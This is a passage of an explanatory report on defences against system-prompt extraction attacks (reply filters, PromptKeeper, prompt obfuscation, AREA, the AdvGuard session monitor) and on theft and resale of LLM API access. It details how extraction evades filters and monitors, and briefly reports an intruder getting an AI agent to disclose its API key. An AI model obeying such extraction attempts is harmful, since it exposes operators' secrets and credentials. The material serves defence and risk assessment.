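The choice of model may matter more than the wording. The 50 models that kept the secret code in Serpa and colleagues' test had only a firm instruction in the prompt. The models in LeakBench are years older and much smaller. LeakBench's results are good evidence of how the defences compare on weak models, but they don't show how much the elaborate defences would add to a plain instruction on a strong model.

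### Filters that compare the reply with the prompt

A filter checks the model's replies without changing the model. In the version that Das and colleagues describe, the platform blocks any reply that contains the entire system prompt, or any run of consecutive words from it longer than a set threshold, and shows the user a stock refusal instead. The check needs only the prompt and the reply, which the platform always has, and it takes almost no computing.

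Suppose an algebra tutor's system prompt contains the sentence "Give one hint at a time and never state the final answer", and a filter blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. The filter blocks a reply that quotes the sentence. It lets through a reply explaining that the tutor gives hints individually and withholds solutions, because that reply shares no five-word sequence with the prompt. It also lets through a faithful translation into Portuguese.

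Jawad and Brunel tested this five-word rule. On GPT-4.1-mini, it reduced the success rate of the usual attack queries from 59 to 3 per cent, but only from 59 to 48 per cent when the queries asked for the answer in another language. The filter was weaker on GPT-5-mini even without translation, cutting the rate from 42 to 18 per cent, probably because that model rarely copied its prompt. Only 2 per cent of attacks on the undefended model produced near-verbatim text, so most of the leaks were already paraphrases. Filters of this kind will catch fewer leaks as models copy their prompts less often.

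Changing the threshold can't fix this, because a translation shares no long run of words with the original. A threshold of two or three words would start to block ordinary lessons, since a maths tutor can hardly avoid phrases like "the final answer". Even a five-word threshold can harm honest users when the prompt contains text that the app is supposed to repeat. If a shop's chatbot has the returns policy in its prompt, the filter would block its answers about returns unless the platform exempted that passage.

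A second model could judge whether a reply gives away the prompt's meaning, which would catch translations of the prompt. This would add a model call to every reply, though, and it would be hard to decide how much a reply may reveal, because the tutor reveals some of its rules every time it gives a hint.

### PromptKeeper's likelihood test

PromptKeeper looks for leaks in the probabilities behind a reply, so it doesn't depend on shared words. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of those probabilities over the T tokens of the reply:

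average log-likelihood = (1/T) × [log p(token 1) + … + log p(token T)]

PromptKeeper compares the result with the range it has recorded for ordinary replies. Text that a model copies from its input is easy to predict, so it tends to have a higher average than text the model composes. If the tutor's normal replies ran from −0.9 to −0.5, for example, a reply averaging −0.1 would stand out, and PromptKeeper would discard it and have the model write another. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, the model writes the replacement under a dummy system prompt, so it has no real prompt to disclose.

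The dummy prompt can also harm honest users. A student whose innocent question sets off the test gets an answer from a model that no longer has the tutor's rules, and that answer may include the full solution. Yang and colleagues found that innocent questions set off the test too often. PromptKeeper assumes that ordinary replies have fairly similar likelihoods, but the likelihoods of replies to open-ended questions varied widely, so many looked like leaks. Usability fell to 4.9, against 7.1 for a plain instruction. Protection also varied by model. The leakage score was about 2.6 on Llama-2 and 2.5 on Mistral, but 5.9 on Llama-3.1, barely better than the plain instruction's 6.1.

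PromptKeeper did much better in the October 2026 study that introduced AdvGuard, a monitoring system. There, two attacks that adjust to the model's replies recovered the exact prompt at most 1 per cent of the time on four small models. But that comparison measured only leakage, not the effect on ordinary answers. A platform that rents its model can run PromptKeeper's test only if the provider returns token probabilities.

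### Replacing the words with learned vectors

Before a model processes a token, it looks the token up in a table and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers. Everything after that step works on the numbers, and a vector doesn't have to correspond to any word. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, used this to remove the readable prompt altogether. They start with random vectors and adjust them until the model answers a set of sample questions as it did under the original prompt. In symbols, they choose the vectors v that minimise

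Σ over questions u of [ CE(M(s,u), M(v,u)) + KL(M(s,u), M(v,u)) ]

M(s,u) is the model's output for question u under the original prompt s, and M(v,u) is its output when the vectors replace that prompt. The cross-entropy (CE) term pushes the model towards the same words, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence term pushes it towards the same probabilities for the words it didn't choose.

An attacker who gets this model to repeat its instructions obtains nothing useful, because vectors have replaced the text. Pape and colleagues tried three ways to recover the original text. The most successful required full access to the model and the vectors, and it produced individual words but no meaningful sentences.

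A related defence, SysVec, injects the vectors into the model's middle layers. Another, ProxyPrompt, as Jawad and Brunel describe it, trains a stand-in for the prompt that works for ordinary questions but is meaningless to anyone who extracts it. All of these defences need access to the model's internals, so a platform that rents a model can't use them unless the provider offers the option. Pape and colleagues also made a version from ordinary tokens, a string that looks like nonsense but can be sent through a normal interface. Finding the string still requires access to a model's internals, and the researchers expected it to preserve less of the original behaviour.

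In LeakBench, prompt obfuscation and SysVec had the lowest leakage scores but also the lowest usability scores. Pape and colleagues had reported that obfuscated prompts produced answers on a par with the original prompt's, and the choice of questions may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues trained the obfuscated prompts on TruthfulQA, a general question set that Pape's team had used in its case study, then tested them on questions written for each prompt. Training preserves only the behaviour that the sample questions bring out. If no sample question comes from a student begging for the answer the night before an exam, the training does nothing to preserve the tutor's rule for that case.

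Tests on complete apps fit this explanation. Prompt obfuscation preserved the style of a role-playing chatbot, but it badly damaged an app with a long list of rules and was unreliable in one that had to search a knowledge base. A lost rule could be a safety rule, and the operator can't check by reading the prompt, because the vectors are unreadable to operators and attackers alike.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem on why replacing a prompt is hard. If k vectors of d numbers each must stand in for any prompt in a set S without confusing two of them, then

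k × d ≥ log|S| / log(2R/η)

where R is the largest size a number may have and η is the smallest difference that training can distinguish. The bound is correct under their assumptions but too low to explain what they measured. Take every possible prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000, and let each number have a thousand distinguishable values. The theorem then requires about 1,700 numbers, fewer than the 4,096 that a typical model of this size uses for a single token. There is plenty of room for the information. The difficulty more likely lies in finding the right vectors from a few hundred examples.

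Training on a single high-end NVIDIA chip took 31 to 39 minutes per prompt for obfuscation and 12 to 30 minutes for SysVec. That is tolerable once, but every edit to the prompt requires retraining.

### AREA: keeping the text and steering attention

Yang and colleagues built AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring) to counter attention drift. It puts eight trained vectors after the protective instruction and leaves the system prompt as readable text, so the vectors don't have to reproduce the tutor's rules.

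Training balances three aims. The first is attention. At the first token of a reply, training minimises

−log( A(instruction) / A(question) )

where A is the average attention on each passage. The value is zero when the two get equal attention, and it falls as the instruction gets more. Yang and colleagues computed this term only on ordinary questions, so that the vectors would learn a general habit and not a response to particular attacks. The second aim is to make the model answer extraction attempts with a set refusal phrase, for which they used just 20 example attacks. The third keeps answers to ordinary questions close to those of the undefended model. When they left that one out, the model produced incoherent text.

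AREA had a leakage score of 1.7, close to the scores of prompt obfuscation and SysVec, the two defences that replace the prompt. The researchers calculated that its usability was more than 33 per cent higher than theirs. For honest users, AREA's usability score was about 7 per cent lower than that of a plain instruction, which seems a reasonable trade-off for the drop in leakage. Training took about nine minutes per prompt. AREA kept its advantage over the other two defences on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and its usability improved with model size.

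The team then attacked its own defence with queries designed by someone who knew how AREA works. These achieved leakage scores of 1.0 to 1.3, against 6.1 to 7.5 on an undefended model. A harder test used an automated attacker that kept revising its queries, with a helper that compared each reply with the true prompt and picked out the closest. No real attacker has such a helper, so this is a worst case. After 90 rounds, the similarity in meaning between replies and prompt reached about 0.67, roughly what a plain instruction allowed against LeakBench's standard queries. Most of what leaked was paraphrase. Giving less weight to usability in training recovered some of the protection.

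Yang and colleagues call AREA a mitigation with no absolute guarantee. It suits whoever holds the model's parameters, such as an app store that hosts both the model and its developers' apps. In tests on complete apps, the software couldn't accept vectors, so the researchers converted the vectors into ordinary tokens, and AREA still worked. A platform might be able to send such tokens to a rented model, but it couldn't have used that model to train them.

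### Watching the whole session

A platform can also look for extraction attempts in the pattern of a user's questions, since filters that check one message at a time often miss them. Yang and colleagues tested DataSentinel, a leading detector of prompt injection, on LeakBench's extraction queries, and it detected 38.3 per cent of them.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (October 2026) introduces AdvGuard, which links a session's queries by similarity and classifies the pattern they form. It reads only what users type, so a platform can place it in front of a rented model. It works in stages:

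1. A small classifier scores each new query for signs of extraction, and AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard converts each remaining query into a vector that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar earlier query in the session. If the two are similar enough, it links them. Its developers set the bar using 10,000 ordinary queries.
3. Linked queries form clusters, and each cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. A standard statistical check, Grubbs' test, picks out a cluster whose score is unusually high compared with the others.
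4. A small neural network examines the cluster's shape and decides whether it looks like extraction. If it does, AdvGuard refuses everything else in that session.

The last stage, a neural network, reduces false alarms caused by legitimate users who repeat themselves. A student who rewrites the same equation six times, for example, produces a cluster with a high score. The score is the sum of the link strengths, so four links of strength 0.8 total 3.2 whether the queries form a chain, in which each rewords the one before, or a star, in which many vary a single original. The neural network uses the arrangement of the links as well as their strengths. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, adding it cut false alarms from 6.7 to 3.2 per cent without increasing the number of missed attacks.

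The developers tested AdvGuard by mixing queries from four families of attack into five sets of ordinary queries, with one hostile query to every nine harmless ones. Its recall, the share of hostile queries it caught, ranged from 91.14 to 100 per cent. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4 per cent of harmless queries, and less than 1 per cent in most combinations of attack and query set. False alarms were most frequent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because such problems resemble one another. AdvGuard would therefore be especially prone to false alarms in an algebra tutor. It delays each query by only 33 milliseconds on average.

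AdvGuard also leaves gaps. It analyses a cluster only when the cluster has 30 queries. Until then, a user faces only the first classifier, which caught 69 per cent of hostile queries when the developers tested it alone on conversational data. The later stages therefore can't stop someone who extracts the prompt on the third try. The design doesn't cover cooperation between accounts or between sessions that the platform can't connect, nor does it cover attacks that arrive through retrieved documents or tools. It clears its records periodically, for example every 24 hours, which helps a patient attacker. All the test queries were in English.

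### Why a small error rate can mean mostly false alarms

The test mix of one hostile query in ten flatters any detector, because real extraction is probably much rarer. Suppose one session in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and the detector catches all of these while wrongly flagging 3.4 per cent of honest sessions. Among 1,000 sessions it raises one true alarm and 999 × 0.034, or about 34, false ones. In general,

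false alarms per true alarm = (1 − b) × f / (b × r)

where b is the share of sessions that are attacks, f is the false-positive rate and r is the recall. With these numbers, a flagged user is innocent about 97 per cent of the time.

This example assumes a false-positive rate of 3.4 per cent for sessions, but AdvGuard's developers measured that rate for queries. The rate for sessions could be much higher. If errors fell at random on 3.4 per cent of queries, half of all honest sessions with 20 queries would contain at least one, and there would be about 500 false alarms for each true one. The rate could also be lower, because AdvGuard refuses every query after it flags a session, so a few wrongly flagged sessions may account for most of the errors.

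At this base rate, a detector that wrongly flagged about one honest session in 1,000 would raise as many false alarms as true ones. Some of AdvGuard's per-query false positive rates were that low, and it had no false positives on several sets. A platform should measure the rate on its own traffic before it lets a detector block users. It could also respond more gently than AdvGuard does, by slowing a flagged session or filtering its replies more strictly, so that a wrongly flagged student loses a few seconds instead of an evening's homework help.

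### Designing for disclosure

All of these defences are based on the assumption that the prompt should stay hidden. OWASP does not regard a system prompt as a secret or a security control, and advises platforms to write one that can leak without harm. It recommends moving secrets and permissions into ordinary code, which enforces permissions the same way every time and leaves an auditable record.

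OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt states limits of $5,000 a day on transactions and $10,000 on loans. If the model enforces those limits, anyone who reads them knows which rules to try to get it to ignore. But reading the transaction limit gains an attacker nothing if the bank's payment system rejects larger transfers whatever the chatbot says.

The same reasoning applies to most of what prompts contain. The travel planner didn't need a mapping-service key in its prompt, because the model could request a route and the app's server could add the key and call the service. The algebra tutor's server already counts daily questions, and it can also check whether an account belongs to a teacher. When an app's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP advises giving each task to a separate agent (a model that can act through tools) with only the permissions it needs.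 It also recommends that a system independent of the model check output for harmful content.

Some content can't be moved out of the system prompt. A model has to read a rule about hints in order to follow it, and no simple program can tell whether an explanation gives too much away. If the platform puts a worked solution in the prompt to help the model write better hints, a determined student may extract it. The platform could instead let the model solve the problem itself, or accept the risk. Instructions on style, teaching method and product design also stay in the prompt, and these are what a competitor would want.

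Once a company has removed the secrets from its system prompt, it can publish the rest. Anthropic already does, and xAI has put Grok's prompt on GitHub. Zheng and colleagues used it to check what they had extracted. They could also read the prompts of OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI because both programming tools are open source. Publication lets users see which rules shape the answers they get, and it removes the need for defences that make those answers worse. It may also improve the rules. WhatsApp would probably have hesitated to tell its chatbot not to recommend a data protection authority if it had expected customers to read the instruction.

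But these companies make their own models, so a rival who copies Grok's prompt doesn't get Grok. For a small platform on a rented model, the prompt may be most of the product. Pape and colleagues compare it to a program's source code, which companies also protect. OWASP is right that people can work out most of the rules by using the app, but working out a tutor's method from hundreds of lessons takes much more effort than copying a page of text. A company can reasonably want to keep its prompt secret for that commercial reason.

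The other argument for secrecy concerns rules against abuse, such as the jailbreak defences in a few leaked prompts. These rules are better kept in a separate filter, whose criteria can stay private even if everything the model reads becomes public.

Given OWASP's advice, companies have no good reason to rely on a prompt's secrecy to protect passwords or enforce permissions. Secrecy has some value for product design, and a protective instruction, a reply filter and a model that resists extraction provide most of that value with little downside for users. A company could also divide the prompt, publishing the rules that limit what users may learn or do and keeping its teaching method private. However, outsiders would have to extract the private part to confirm that no such rules had been left out.

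## Reaching the model provider with exposed or stolen credentials

Anyone with a credential that the provider accepts can reach the provider directly, whether or not the platform's system prompt is secret. Often the credential is the platform's, and a developer left it somewhere public or an intruder took it from a server. It can also belong to a company that has no AI product but has a cloud account that could run one.

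### How credentials get out

Developers can expose an API key simply by publishing it in their software or source code. If the algebra tutor's developers ship their key inside the phone app, encrypting it only delays someone determined to extract it, because the app has to decrypt the key to use it. Keys also become public when a developer pastes one into a program for a quick test and later uploads the whole project to a code-sharing site. Deleting the key afterwards doesn't remove it from the earlier versions the site keeps. The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the security firm Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys exposed online.

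A stolen API key can do a small company serious harm. In February 2026, somebody used a key belonging to a team of three developers in Mexico to run up a bill of about $82,000 in two days, as Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. The team normally spent about $180 a month on AI services, so the bill equaled about 38 years of their usual spending.

A platform that hosts an open-weight model can also leave its server open. If nobody sets up a login, the server will answer requests from anyone who finds it. Le Café du Geek's *LLMjacking* reports that Google's researchers saw automated programs looking for such servers to install models the intruders chose. An open gateway can do more damage because it may hold keys for several providers.

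The intruders Google studied most often got in with a stolen cloud credential. The large cloud companies sell access to AI models alongside storage and servers, so a login or machine credential for a cloud account may also give access to the models. In several cases the victim had not enabled any AI service, and the intruders enabled it themselves. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026), a Polish report, notes that a company that does not use language models can therefore still become a victim.

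Several of these weaknesses contributed to a theft from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a Google login. The researcher had relied largely on AI to write the app, which had a fail-open flaw, meaning that it let everyone in when the login check broke. The machine stayed open to the internet for several days, and an intruder found it and got one of the agents to disclose the API key. A key that an agent can access is exposed in much the same way as a password in a system prompt.

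Over three weeks the intruder used model credits worth about $600,000. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

### Which controls are left

The platform's controls disappear to different degrees, depending on what the intruder holds.

| What the intruder holds | What is left of the platform's controls | What is left of the provider's controls |
|---|---|---|
| A provider API key | None | Refusals, filters, rate limits and monitoring, all applied to the key's owner |
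| An ordinary gateway credential | Gateway quotas and filters, and the system prompt if the gateway adds it | All |
| Administrator access to a gateway | Only what the intruder chooses to leave | All, applied to the platform's account |
| A cloud identity with wide permissions | None | Refusals and filters, but the intruder may be able to lift spending limits and switch off alerts |
| An open server running an open-weight model | Any limits built into the server | None, because there is no provider, though the model may still refuse some requests |

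Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how intruders with privileged developer accounts can create new keys, remove billing limits and disable usage alerts and logs. Spending limits are therefore much less useful against an intruder whose account can change them.

The danger of a stolen key also depends on which models it gives access to. METR treats keys to public models as fairly low-risk, and keys to unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards as more sensitive. The key stolen in March was for public models, so the loss was mostly financial. A more sensitive key would have let the thief avoid the provider's protections as well as the platform's.

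Even an ordinary key can be used to harm people other than its owner. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* reports that the security firm Bitsight found a seller on a criminal forum offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The article adds that this setup sidesteps the provider's safety training, but a stolen key doesn't do that by itself. The tool would also need a jailbreak, or tasks that the model doesn't recognise as harmful.

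### From one incident to a trade

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who took cloud credentials from a poorly maintained web server and tried to run Anthropic's Claude models with them. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services. Brucato concluded that they meant to sell the access to other criminals.

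The article's figure of more than $46,000 a day is a calculation of the worst case, and no victim received that bill. Brucato took the cloud company's default limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, the average of Claude 2's input and output prices, and four regions where the intruder could use the full limit at once:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

Later in 2024 Sysdig raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus, according to CyberInsider. By then intruders had also started enabling models that victims had left off. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that requests rose tenfold during July 2024. Microsoft later sued a group it calls Storm-2139 over access to Microsoft's AI services.

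In January 2026 the security company Pillar Security published *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, in which Cohen and Fogel (2026) report results from a honeypot, a decoy system that researchers leave open to see who attacks it. Their honeypot imitated common mistakes, such as a model server without a login, and recorded 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days. They reported an average of 972 sessions a day, but 35,000 divided by 40 is 875, so the daily figure seems approximate.

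The honeypot recorded attempts on a decoy, so the study can't measure how many real companies lose money to theft or how much they lose. A session may be only an automated check that the server exists. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. The researchers linked that campaign to break-ins, not to reselling models. Because the decoy had no login, the study couldn't test the claim that requiring one would eliminate opportunistic attacks, although that seems likely for attackers looking for unprotected servers.

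The honeypot gives better evidence on speed. Attempts began within hours after a server appeared in public internet scans, so an obscure address offers little protection. One group's checks came two to eight hours after public scans on average.

Google's threat researchers and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had handled cases that year in finance, retail, technology and transport. According to Infosecurity Magazine, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and total charges at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off access. In one case, an intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million, and supplied the access to a resale service.

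Unit 42 also reports cases costing nearly $1 million. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a May 2026 incident documented by CrowdStrike, another security company. An intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling slowed the traffic. Many of the requests seemed to come from a reseller's customers. CrowdStrike did not publish a cost for the incident.

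These accounts show how severe a theft can be, but not how common theft is. They come from companies that sell security services, and they cover victims who noticed the charges and called for help. For example, none of Google's cases was in Europe, which may reflect where Mandiant was working more than where thieves are. Jamie Collier of Google's threat team told Infor.pl that Google had seen only a few such incidents at the start of the year and now sees a real ecosystem. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the average advertised price of an AI account on underground forums more than doubled in 2026. That also suggests demand is growing, though better models may explain some of the rise.

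### How much a spending cap would save

Nearly $1 million over eight hours and 500,000 calls works out to about $125,000 an hour and $2 a call. At that rate, spending would reach a hard cap of $5,000 a day in 2.4 minutes. No employee could read an alert, work out which key was responsible and revoke it in that time, so the cap has to block further calls automatically.

A cap also acts late, because the provider has to add up usage before it knows that an account has reached its limit. The final bill is roughly

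bill = cap + spending per hour × delay in hours

The providers acknowledge the delay. OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that requests fail once tracked spending reaches a hard limit, but that enforcement "is not instantaneous", so the bill can slightly exceed the limit. Google introduced monthly caps for individual projects on its Gemini API in March 2026 (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). According to PPC Land, those caps take about ten minutes to act, and the user pays for anything spent in the meantime. Google Cloud has a similar feature. IT Brief UK reported in July that it was meant to act within minutes, whereas some other cloud charges can take hours to reconcile.

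The table applies a $5,000 cap and a ten-minute delay to the thefts above, assuming that each thief spent at a steady rate.

| Case | Charges | Average per hour | Time to reach $5,000 | Extra spending during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | $600,000 in three weeks | $1,190 | 4.2 hours | $200 |
| Three developers in Mexico | $82,314 in 48 hours | $1,715 | 2.9 hours | $290 |
| Google's one-day figure | $100,000 in 24 hours | $4,170 | 1.2 hours | $690 |
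| Google's eight-hour case | $1 million in 8 hours | $125,000 | 2.4 minutes | $20,800 |

In the fastest case, spending during the delay would be four times the cap. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* recommends setting the budget slightly below the real limit, which would not be nearly enough at that speed. Still, the cap would have reduced the victim's bill from nearly $1 million to about $26,000. In the other three cases, the delay hardly matters.

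The harder problem has been getting a spending cap at all. METR could not have capped its key at the time of the theft because the provider offered no limit for keys with free credits. Google introduced project caps a month after the theft in Mexico. OpenAI's project budgets once only triggered alerts and did not stop requests, as a user complained on its developer forum in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*.

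OpenAI's current hard limits are monthly, so a busy platform can lose a lot of money before reaching its limit. If the tutoring company legitimately spends $100,000 a month, its cap must be higher than that, and a thief who steals the key on the first day could spend $100,000 in 48 minutes at the speed of Google's eight-hour case. OpenAI notes that the limit resets with the next monthly cycle, so a stolen key that nobody has revoked starts working again. A daily cap in the platform's own gateway can act without delay because the gateway can refuse a request before forwarding it, but it doesn't stop a thief who uses the provider key to call the provider directly.

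Rate limits fill part of this gap, since they restrict how fast anyone can spend. OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to set request and token limits for one model in one project. If the tutor never needs more than 200,000 tokens a minute and tokens cost an average of $5 per million, a limit at that level holds a thief to $1 a minute, or $60 an hour. But many accounts have limits far above what they use. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes how an intruder with wide permissions in a cloud account can also get past a limit on each identity by creating more identities.

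A hard cap also stops legitimate traffic. A thief who uses up the tutor's budget leaves students without help until someone raises the cap. If each app has its own project and cap, a key stolen from a developer's test project can't use up the tutor's budget.

### Keeping the key on the server

Keeping the provider key on the platform's server prevents anyone from extracting it from the app. Someone who takes the app apart will still find the server's address and can send requests to it. The server must therefore control who can use it, or it becomes another open gateway. Cohen and Fogel observed attackers targeting customer chatbots that had no login or rate limit.

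The server can give each student a short-lived credential after login. This is a small piece of data that names the student, the permitted model, the allowed rate of requests and an expiry time. The server signs it cryptographically, so the gateway can detect any change to those fields. If a credential lasts 15 minutes and allows ten requests a minute, and each request costs one cent, a thief who copies it can spend at most

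15 × 10 × $0.01 = $1.50

Renewal is the weak point, because malware on the student's phone could request a new credential whenever the old one expires. An intruder who steals the login session can do the same, and the security company Blackpanda notes that a strong login check doesn't prevent this, since the stolen session has already passed it. But the thief gets only one student's allowance, and the platform can end that student's session without affecting anyone else.

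The platform can apply the same idea to its own connection with the provider or cloud company. Many cloud systems can issue a temporary credential to a server that proves its identity, so nobody has to store a permanent key on it. Unit 42 recommends replacing long-term keys with short-term ones for this reason, and sending all model traffic through a gateway that ties each request to a verified machine. Temporary credentials are a weak defence if a permanent key can still create them. In the CrowdStrike case, the intruder had a long-term key that couldn't reach the models at first, and used it to get temporary credentials and higher permissions.

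App attestation checks whether a request comes from the genuine app. The server sends the phone a random number. The phone's operating system, or the company behind it, returns a signed statement that contains the number and identifies the app. The server verifies the signature, checks the number to prevent reuse of an old statement, and only then issues a short-lived credential. This stops scripts and altered copies of the app from posing as the real one.

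Attestation doesn't stop a person who automates the genuine app on a real phone, and a phone whose owner has disabled its protections may produce misleading results. Ordinary websites have no equally strong check, so a platform that also runs in a browser has to rely on logins and quotas there. Attestation also doesn't help once someone has the provider key, because the provider never checks for it.

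### Limiting what a stolen key opens

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions it needs. Google's recommendations, as Infor.pl lists them, include separate keys for different models and environments, so that the key for a simple tool can't be used to access the most expensive models. Companies should also block AI services in parts of the cloud account that don't use them, and treat any unauthorised activation of one as a serious security incident. Blocking is relevant to the cases in which intruders switched the services on. Brucato found in 2024 that the cloud companies' approval step for new models was often only a minor obstacle, and warned against treating it as a security measure.

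The account that runs the tutor needs only to call one model and has no reason to raise its own spending cap, create keys or turn off logging. If only a separate administrator account can do those things, an intruder who takes over the tutor's server stays under the cap. The administrator account then becomes the better target, so it should have phishing-resistant multi-factor login, such as a hardware key. Google's researchers saw one group use a fake portal to trick visitors into pasting in an active access token, which got the group past both passwords and ordinary multi-factor checks.

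In March, least privilege limited what the thief could take from METR. The researcher whose machine was open had no access to sensitive data or to keys for sensitive models, so the thief couldn't get them from that machine. In May, METR exposed a database through a public web service. The database was supposed to hold only less sensitive results, but some output from sensitive models had been put there by mistake and was exposed too. METR believes that no attacker read it.

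The provider's optional network allow-list, which restricts where requests can come from, suits the tutor well because its gateway probably sends requests from a few fixed addresses. The list would be short, and a key copied into a reseller's system would not work there. Unit 42 recommends network boundaries for this situation. An allow-list does not stop an intruder who stays inside the victim's systems. Mandiant observed one attacker running a campaign from a victim's own cloud environment, so the requests came from legitimate addresses. But the intruder then has to keep a foothold there, which the victim can find and remove.

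IP allow-lists can't protect a key inside a phone app, because users connect from anywhere. They also need exact addresses, because approving a cloud company's entire address range would let in its other customers, including any thief who rents a server there.

### Finding leaked keys and patching gateways

Providers often give their keys a recognisable prefix and length, so a program can search code for them. The best time to search is before the developer uploads the code, because blocking the upload delays the developer by only a few minutes. If a key has already become public, the code-sharing site can notify the provider, which can revoke it automatically.

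Revocation has to be fast. Unit 42 responded to cases in which attackers added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes, so an email that the developer reads hours later won't help. Automatic revocation can break an app that depends on the key. Using separate keys for testing and for the live service makes this less likely, and a platform can keep a replacement ready for the live key.

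Scanning public code won't find keys stolen from private places. Unit 42 describes malicious software packages that steal credentials from developers' machines and then spread through the code those developers release. Google found an exposed criminal server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, and reports that attackers now search the configuration files of AI programming tools. Replacing keys regularly limits how long a stolen key works, but only if the intruder has lost access to the machine, since otherwise they can take the new key too.

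Gateways need timely updates because one flaw can expose every key they hold. Help Net Security reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Google didn't specify which versions the flaw affected, so operators have to check with the developers.

Updating too quickly is also risky, because a platform that installs every new version immediately may install a malicious one. Attackers have compromised LiteLLM's supply chain, which KPMG's *AI's Emerging Threat* cites as an example of how they target the building blocks of AI apps. A sensible compromise is for the platform to wait a few days before installing routine updates, but to apply fixes for known flaws as soon as it has checked that they come from the developers. It should also keep the gateway's administration page off the public internet,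 so that a missed update is less dangerous.

### Noticing unusual use

Knowing its normal traffic makes it easier for a platform to set up caps and allow-lists, and helps it spot theft. Each request from a thief can look legitimate, but Shivam lists patterns that reveal theft, including a sudden rise in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, and activity outside working hours. Almost any alert based on past spending would have worked for the developers in Mexico, because at the thief's average rate the charges passed a normal month's bill in just over six minutes.

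Misuse was harder to notice at METR because its evaluations legitimately use enormous numbers of tokens and its staff were used to seeing spurious rate-limit errors. Some staff couldn't see on the internal dashboard which requests the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no budget ran out. METR has since added spending alerts where possible, set up monitoring for unusual key use and worked to remove meaningless alerts.

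Spending alerts also miss a thief's first check that a key works. One group that collected keys from public code tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A platform can catch some of these checks by alerting on where requests come from. If the tutor's key has only been used from two servers, a single request from a third address is suspicious even if it costs a fraction of a cent.

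Logs help to establish what a thief did, but the cloud service in Sysdig's 2024 case recorded only that a call had taken place unless the customer turned on recording of prompts and replies. Brucato found that the intruders checked this setting, and that a program they appeared to use was designed to avoid keys from accounts with full logging. Full logging may therefore also deter some thieves. The algebra tutor's full logs would contain everything its fourteen-year-old users type, so the company would need to restrict who can read the logs and delete them after a short period.

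## Resold and pooled access to models

Thieves often sell stolen model access to people who can't or won't buy from the provider. Resellers also open accounts under false names and collect free trial credits. But many legitimate companies sell access to other companies' models too, so buying access indirectly isn't suspicious in itself.

### Four ways to buy a model indirectly

A cloud company may sell a model with the provider's agreement, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models. A router such as OpenRouter offers many models through one interface and discloses which company serves each request. A self-hosted gateway, like the tutoring company's, forwards requests using its owner's key. The operator of a shadow API sells access through a route it doesn't document.

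| Route | Whose credentials reach the provider | Does the buyer know where requests go? | Whom the provider can hold responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud channel | The customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer, through the cloud company |
| Router that discloses its source | The router's, or the customer's own | Yes | The router, and any user whose identifier it passes on |
| Self-hosted gateway | The owner's | Yes | The owner |
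| Shadow API | The reseller's, often many accounts | No | An account that may be in a false name |

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, count a service as a shadow API only if it bypasses regional restrictions, sells access on its own credentials and doesn't document its route. The software a service runs on isn't enough to identify it as a shadow API, because 11 of the 17 they identified ran on open-source gateway programs that a company can also use with its own keys.

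### Why people buy from resellers

Many buyers live where the provider doesn't sell. For example, OpenAI's API isn't directly available in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that for national security reasons it doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Other buyers can't use the provider's payment methods, but many shadow APIs accept Alipay or WeChat.

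Some buyers want a lower price. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, an identity security company, found a service charging 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. The service advertised that it pooled cloud accounts with free credits, such as $100 for a new account. At those prices, a reseller earns only $5 to $15 from each $100 credit, so it needs a steady supply of new accounts. A configuration error revealed that the service had 881 users. Help Net Security describes another service that charged about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited access, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers believe it could profit only by using stolen keys.

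But low prices can't explain all the demand. One service that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested charged the official rate for GPT-5 and about seven times the official rate for an older Gemini model. Its customers probably wanted access or a convenient way to pay.

### An audit of shadow APIs

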